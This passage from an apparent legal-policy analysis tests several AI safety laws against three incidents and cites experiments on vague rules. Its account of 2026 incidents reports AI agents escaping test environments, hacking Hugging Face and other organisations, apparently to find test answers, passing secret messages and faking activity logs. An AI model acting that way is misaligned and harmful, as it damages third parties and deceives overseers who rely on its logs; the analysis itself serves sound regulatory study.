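A safety threshold for AI encourages the same behaviour. If Birch promises to add safeguards once a model breaks into a test network in 10 per cent of attempts, its managers may look for a version of the test on which the model scores 9 per cent. A duty to use appropriate safeguards would give them no threshold to stay below. The accounting result is more relevant to AI developers than to small companies, because a developer like Birch would have a large legal team to find the weak points of a precise rule.

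*Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type* (Jamal and Tan, 2010) tested how experienced financial managers would report a lease when they had an incentive to keep it off the balance sheet. Broad principles restrained them best when the auditor was also inclined to apply principles rather than look for technical compliance. A vague duty on AI developers may likewise do little if the people who check them only compare documents with a list. Two differences make this evidence less relevant to AI. Accountants broadly agree on when a lease is in effect a purchase, whereas AI developers have no such agreement about testing. Finance chiefs also expect an outside auditor to question their choices.

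### When vagueness becomes an excuse

A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) asked 1,620 Americans to move a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light. Each started with 20 points, worth £1, and lost one point every second until they finished. The rule was to wait for green, which came after 12 seconds. Everyone knew there was no penalty for breaking it.

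When the light changed directly from red to green, 58 per cent of people waited for green. For other participants, the researchers made the rule ambiguous by adding a yellow light for the last three seconds before green, and only 39 per cent waited. The rule had not changed, but many people went on yellow and gained up to 15 pence. In a second study, with 1,606 people, participants disapproved less of going early when the light was yellow.

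The results may differ because of whether anyone checks the decision afterwards. A finance chief who stretches a vague standard has to worry that an auditor, a regulator or a court will disagree, so a careful choice is safest. The participants at the traffic light knew that nobody would question them, so they could safely use the ambiguity as an excuse. No single experiment compared the two situations, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

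If it is right, a credible enforcer matters more for a general duty on AI developers than for a list of precise bans. Birch's promise under SB 53 to "take the answers into account" resembles the yellow light more than the accounting standard, because the state may never challenge how Birch interprets it. The experiment is otherwise only loosely comparable, since its participants were anonymous individuals playing for small sums, whereas a company's decision to release a model involves many people and far more money.

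Legal duties can influence people even when penalties are too weak to deter them. In the experiment described in *Laws and Norms*, participants could benefit themselves by taking actions that might cost strangers money. Liability made them treat the strangers better. Strict liability, which required payment for any harm, appeared to have a greater effect than a negligence rule, which required payment only when the harmful action caused a net loss to society. The moral message of a duty may therefore be weaker when it comes with a calculation of costs and benefits. A frontier developer's shareholders and competitors would probably weaken that message further.

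### The influence of what rivals do

*Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) found that people complied about equally with precise and vague laws when they had no information about what others did. Once participants learned about social norms, the two kinds of law had different effects. Norms of breaking the law influenced people much more than norms of obeying it. A second study found a similar relationship between vagueness and self-interest.

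Molleman and colleagues measured the same imbalance. In some versions of their experiment, with no yellow light, participants first watched a recording of an earlier player's choice. When that player waited for green, 64 per cent of participants waited, only slightly more than the 58 per cent who waited without seeing anyone. When the player ignored the red light at once, 47 per cent waited. When the player waited for nine seconds and then went early, only 39 per cent did. Adding the yellow light to the nine-second example did not lower compliance further, which suggests that many people need only one excuse to break the rule.

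AI developers watch one another far more closely than most companies do, because they are few and compete for the same customers and staff. If companies respond as the participants did, one developer's weak safety plan could lower its rivals' standards more than a strong plan would raise them.

Companies under a duty of reasonable care have a reason to copy a rival's stronger plan, because a court can use that plan as evidence against them. The players in the traffic-light experiment had no such reason to copy the person who waited, so companies may respond differently.

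## The same three incidents under each law

Applying each law to the same three incidents makes the differences between the laws easier to see. One incident happened in 2026, one is a typical case of AI-generated sexual images, and one is hypothetical. The comparison treats SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act as if both were in force.

### Agents that left their test environments

In mid-2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and the test environment had no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had reached the internet anyway and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

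Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published their findings in late August. According to Pho's article in Mission Local, METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

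Anthropic responded by reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it announced that its models had hacked three other organisations, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had given the models internet access, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another case, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May.

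### The official response

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, added that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

In September, two years after vetoing tougher rules, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, none of which is law yet, came out on 18 November, two days after the attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards,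 and independent testers would check models during training as well as after release. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, the Commission asked, among other things, whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. The German website may be one. By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

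### A chatbot and a market crash

In the second incident, Birch, the imaginary developer, sells a general-purpose chatbot to the public. Some users upload photos of colleagues and ask for nude versions. Birch never wanted this, but it released the chatbot knowing from its own tests that the filter missed one in five such requests. Thousands of women find fake nude pictures of themselves online.

In the third, 50 trading firms use Birch's most capable model to decide what to buy and sell. One morning a news agency publishes a confusing report about European banks. Every copy of the model interprets it the same way and recommends selling, and staff at each firm approve the sale. Each firm sells bank shares that were worth $400 million before the report. Because they all sell at once, they get 10 per cent less than that, so their combined loss is

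50 × $400 million × 10 per cent = $2 billion

The report turns out to be harmless and prices recover by the evening, but the firms' clients, mostly pension funds, no longer own the shares. Nobody committed a crime, and any firm could have stopped the model at any time. Each had tested the model alone and found nothing wrong. Only Birch could have seen the danger, and it warned nobody. It knew how many firms used the model, and its tests had shown that separate copies, given the same news, made the same trade in 95 of 100 runs.

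### The results

In the table, "banned" means the law names the practice and the developer has broken the ban. "Caught by a general duty" means a broad standard applies and an authority or victim would have a serious case. A ban on "unreasonable risk" counts as a general duty because it names no practice in advance. Several entries are predictions about questions that no court has decided.

| Law | Agents leave their tests | Chatbot makes sexual images | $2 billion trading loss |
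|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, if enacted | Caught by a general duty | Not reached | Not reached |
| SB 53 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| RAISE Act, first version | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| RAISE Act, amended | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Not reached | Banned | Not reached |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Caught by a general duty | Not reached | Caught by a general duty |
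| Texas's list | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Negligence law | Caught by a general duty | Not reached | Not reached |

Nineteen of the 24 entries are "not reached". Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a developer could still owe a penalty if it had broken its own safety plan or misled the public about catastrophic risk. The table omits these penalties because they depend on what the company chose to promise or say.

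### Why the agents escaped most of the laws too

SB 53 did not cover the agents, although its definition of catastrophic risk mentions both cyberattacks and models that evade control. The attack was too small to be a catastrophe, and a smaller loss of control counts only if it causes "death or bodily injury". If the agents had broken into a hospital and one patient had died as a result, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it within 15 days, but not to build a better test environment.

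Under SB 53, a model that deceives its developer can trigger a report even if nobody is hurt. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. But the law's text excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, not faked logs. The state would still have had to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Snow testified before METR and Redwood published their findings, so state officials had already decided that no report was due when the best evidence for requiring one came out.

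Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, though several of its clauses would not have helped. The ban on dangerous models and the duty to put safeguards in place before use both exempted "training or reasonable evaluation". The attorney general could have argued that a poorly contained hacking test is not reasonable evaluation, but OpenAI could plausibly have replied that nobody can measure how well a model hacks without letting it try.

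The residual duty in section 22603(a)(8) had no such exception. It applied before training began, which was too early for most purposes. Here the timing would have helped the state, because every developer knows before training that it will test the model for dangerous abilities, and a careful developer plans how to contain those tests.

The state would also have had to connect the escape to a critical harm, since Hugging Face lost far less than $500 million. It could have argued that agents able to break into a technology company unaided might do the same to a power grid. If that argument succeeded, the theft of private code would probably have been enough for a penalty. For a model that cost $500 million in computing power to train, the penalty for a first violation could have been up to $50 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

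The result for the first RAISE Act is less clear than the table shows. The Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack, but its duty to implement appropriate safeguards and its ban on unreasonable risk both applied to the deployment of a model. To use either provision, the state would have had to argue that testing a prototype counted as deploying it. A company could therefore have experimented carelessly on a model that was too dangerous to release, with no duty except to report what went wrong.

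Article 55 covers the agents only if the Commission defeats the research exemption. The Commission should find this easier for any model already on the EU market when it escaped than for OpenAI's unreleased prototype. The same break-in could therefore violate the Act for one model but not the other. If the exemption fails, the Commission would have little trouble showing that the risk was systemic, because the code of practice lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that every signatory must assess.

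Negligence law has no exemption for research. No human attacker came between OpenAI and the harm, so Hugging Face could sue OpenAI without blaming it for a criminal's choices. California also no longer lets a developer argue in its defence that the AI acted autonomously. Computer records should make causation easier to prove than in most AI cases. The main doubt is about damages, because a court would probably accept that the agents had interfered with the company's servers but might treat some of the cost of investigating the breach as purely financial loss.

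Unlike SB 53, a negligence court would also distinguish between the developers' mistakes. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw, although the attorney general alleges that earlier warnings should have prompted more caution. Anthropic's models got out through an error in the company's own settings, which a simple check might have found. The attack on Hugging Face was larger, but Anthropic's error may be easier to call careless.

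The Texas ban on encouraging crime does not apply, because it covers systems intended to encourage a person to commit a crime. These agents did the hacking themselves, and OpenAI did not intend them to attack anyone outside the test.

### Why only Article 5 covers the images

Birch's chatbot has thousands of innocent uses, but Birch still breaks Article 5 because its own tests showed that the safeguards were inadequate. The entry "banned" therefore depends on a judgement about care. It also depends on the date, because the chatbot would not have broken Article 5 before 2 December 2026.

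Texas's ban on the same subject does not cover Birch, because nobody could show that Birch built a general-purpose chatbot with the "sole intent" of producing illegal deepfakes.

Article 55 does not cover this harm to thousands of people's fundamental rights because small models already make such pictures, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. Birch's large number of users makes the harm worse but does not change this. The Commission could argue that Birch's model produces more convincing pictures from simpler requests, but it would be easier to use Article 5.

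The American frontier laws do not cover the images. Only SB 1047 had a catch-all, which was limited to harms comparable in severity to the disasters it listed, and fake nude pictures do not meet that standard.

The entry for negligence law is less certain. A woman in this position suffers humiliation and distress, and American courts usually refuse damages for careless conduct that causes only distress, unless the defendant had a special relationship with the victim or put her in physical danger. She would have a better claim if the distress made her physically ill. She could also sue whoever made or shared the picture for invasion of privacy, if she could identify them.

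Broad laws outside the table might fill part of the gap. California's unfair competition law, which the attorney general is using against OpenAI, bans "unfair" business practices without listing them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a very large platform that built Birch's chatbot into its service would have to assess and reduce the risk.

### Why the trading loss escapes almost everything

The pension funds' $2 billion loss is twice SB 53's minimum for property damage, but it does not count because the funds lost the money on shares, and section 22757.16 excludes "loss of value of equity". The New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, contains the same exclusion in section 1423. The exclusion sensibly prevents a fall in a developer's own share price from counting as a catastrophe, but it also covers shares in other companies.

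Removing the exclusion would not be enough to bring the incident under SB 53. If the firms had sold government bonds, the full $2 billion would have counted as loss of property, but SB 53 still would not have covered the risk because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime without meaningful human oversight or evade control. If the model had instead tricked the funds out of the same bonds by making false statements without human oversight, SB 53 would have covered the risk, even though the funds would have lost the same amount.

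The first RAISE Act also required a weapon or a model's criminal conduct. The entry for SB 1047 is "not reached", even though $2 billion is four times the minimum damage in the bill's other categories, because its catch-all covered only harms "to public safety and security". The catch-all might have covered a crash that stopped hospitals from paying for medicine, but probably not one that only caused pension funds a morning's losses.

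Article 55 is the only provision in the table that covers the trading loss, and Birch would dispute that it applies. Birch could argue that herd selling is an old problem and not specific to the most advanced models. Trading programs far simpler than a frontier model contributed to a sudden crash in American share prices in May 2010. The Commission's best reply would be that 50 competing firms trusted a single general-purpose model with these decisions because of its advanced capabilities. The code of practice also gives threats to economic security as an example of a systemic risk.

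The Commission would then have to show that the risk had a significant impact on the EU market, which would be easier if European banks and pension funds bore most of the loss. Birch's failure to act on its own test results would help the Commission prove negligence, which it must do to impose a fine. Birch could have reduced the risk at little expense by warning its customers that copies of the model tend to make the same trade, or by advising them to delay large sales the model recommended.

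The pension funds probably can't recover their losses under negligence law because those losses are purely financial. The trading firms have contracts with Birch, but Birch's lawyers will have tried to use those contracts to limit its liability.

Financial regulation applies to the trading firms. In 2013, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight Capital $12 million after faulty trading software had cost the firm more than $460 million. Such regulation requires a firm to control its own orders. Each firm in this incident did so, but the danger came from 50 firms relying on one supplier. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose obligations only on developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered auditors and companies that provide computing power. None of the three regulates a company just because it uses a model to trade.

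### The five questions for every law

The answers to the five questions from the beginning explain most of these results.

| Law | Is the class of harms open? | Who sets the standard of conduct? | Which models and stages? | Can an authority act before harm? | Do other duties survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, if enacted | Partly: any grave harm to public safety and security | Courts | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, from before training | Yes, through an injunction | Yes |
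| SB 53 | No | The developer | Above 10^26 operations, including internal use | Only if the developer breaks its plan, misleads the public or fails to publish | Yes, except local rules on catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, first version | No | Courts | Frontier models of developers that spent over $100 million on computing, mainly at deployment | Yes, through penalties and injunctions | Yes |
| RAISE Act, amended | No | The developer, though a state office may demand more information | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, or if the developer does not register | Yes |
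| Article 5 | No | Legislators, though authorities and courts judge safeguards against sexual images | AI systems of any size, once on the market or in use | Yes | Other EU law does, but stricter national AI rules may not |
| Article 55 | Yes, if the risk is specific to the most advanced models | The developer at first, then the Commission | Normally above 10^25 operations, with testing before release in dispute | Yes | As under Article 5 |
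| Texas's list | No | Legislators | Any AI system developed or deployed in Texas | Yes, after 60 days' notice | Mostly, but not local AI rules |
| Negligence law | Partly: any activity, but mainly injury and damage to property | Courts | All models at all stages | Rarely | Yes, unless federal law displaces negligence claims |

Only the three laws whose class of harms is at least partly open have a "caught by a general duty" entry. The first RAISE Act shows that a general duty is not enough without an open class of harms. Its duty could have required precautions that the drafters had not thought of, but it applied only to the kinds of harm they had foreseen.

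An open class of harms would also achieve little by itself. If California removed the three routes and the equity exclusion from SB 53, so that it covered any loss above $1 billion, Birch would have to describe in its safety plan how it approached the risk of a market crash. It could promise to "monitor customer feedback", keep that promise and still let the crash happen. A law catches unlisted conduct only if it leaves the class of harms open and lets somebody other than the developer decide whether the precautions were good enough. Article 55 relies on the Commission to challenge Birch's own criteria, so the trading loss could still be missed if nobody at the AI Office examined that part of Birch's assessment.

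The stage at which a duty begins matters most for the agents. Negligence law applies to tests as well as products, and SB 1047's residual duty began before training. Which models a law covers also matters, but all three incidents involved very large models, so coverage is not a problem here. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first RAISE Act also covered a cheaper model that a developer had trained to imitate a frontier model, if the computing for that training cost more than $5 million.

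Savings clauses helped victims less than their broad wording suggests. SB 53 preserves every negligence claim, but the victims of the images and the crash probably don't have one.

The EU did better because its law combines a list of banned uses with a general duty of care. Article 5 covers the images, which are too ordinary to fall under a duty about the most advanced models, and Article 55 covers the agents and the crash, which no legislator had listed. The law still does not cover harms that are neither on the list nor specific to the largest models.

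California's new recommendations would bring its law closer to Article 55 by letting the state set standards and requiring independent checks before release. With those changes, the law could cover future escapes like the one at OpenAI. It still would not cover the trading loss unless the legislature also rewrote the definition of catastrophic risk.
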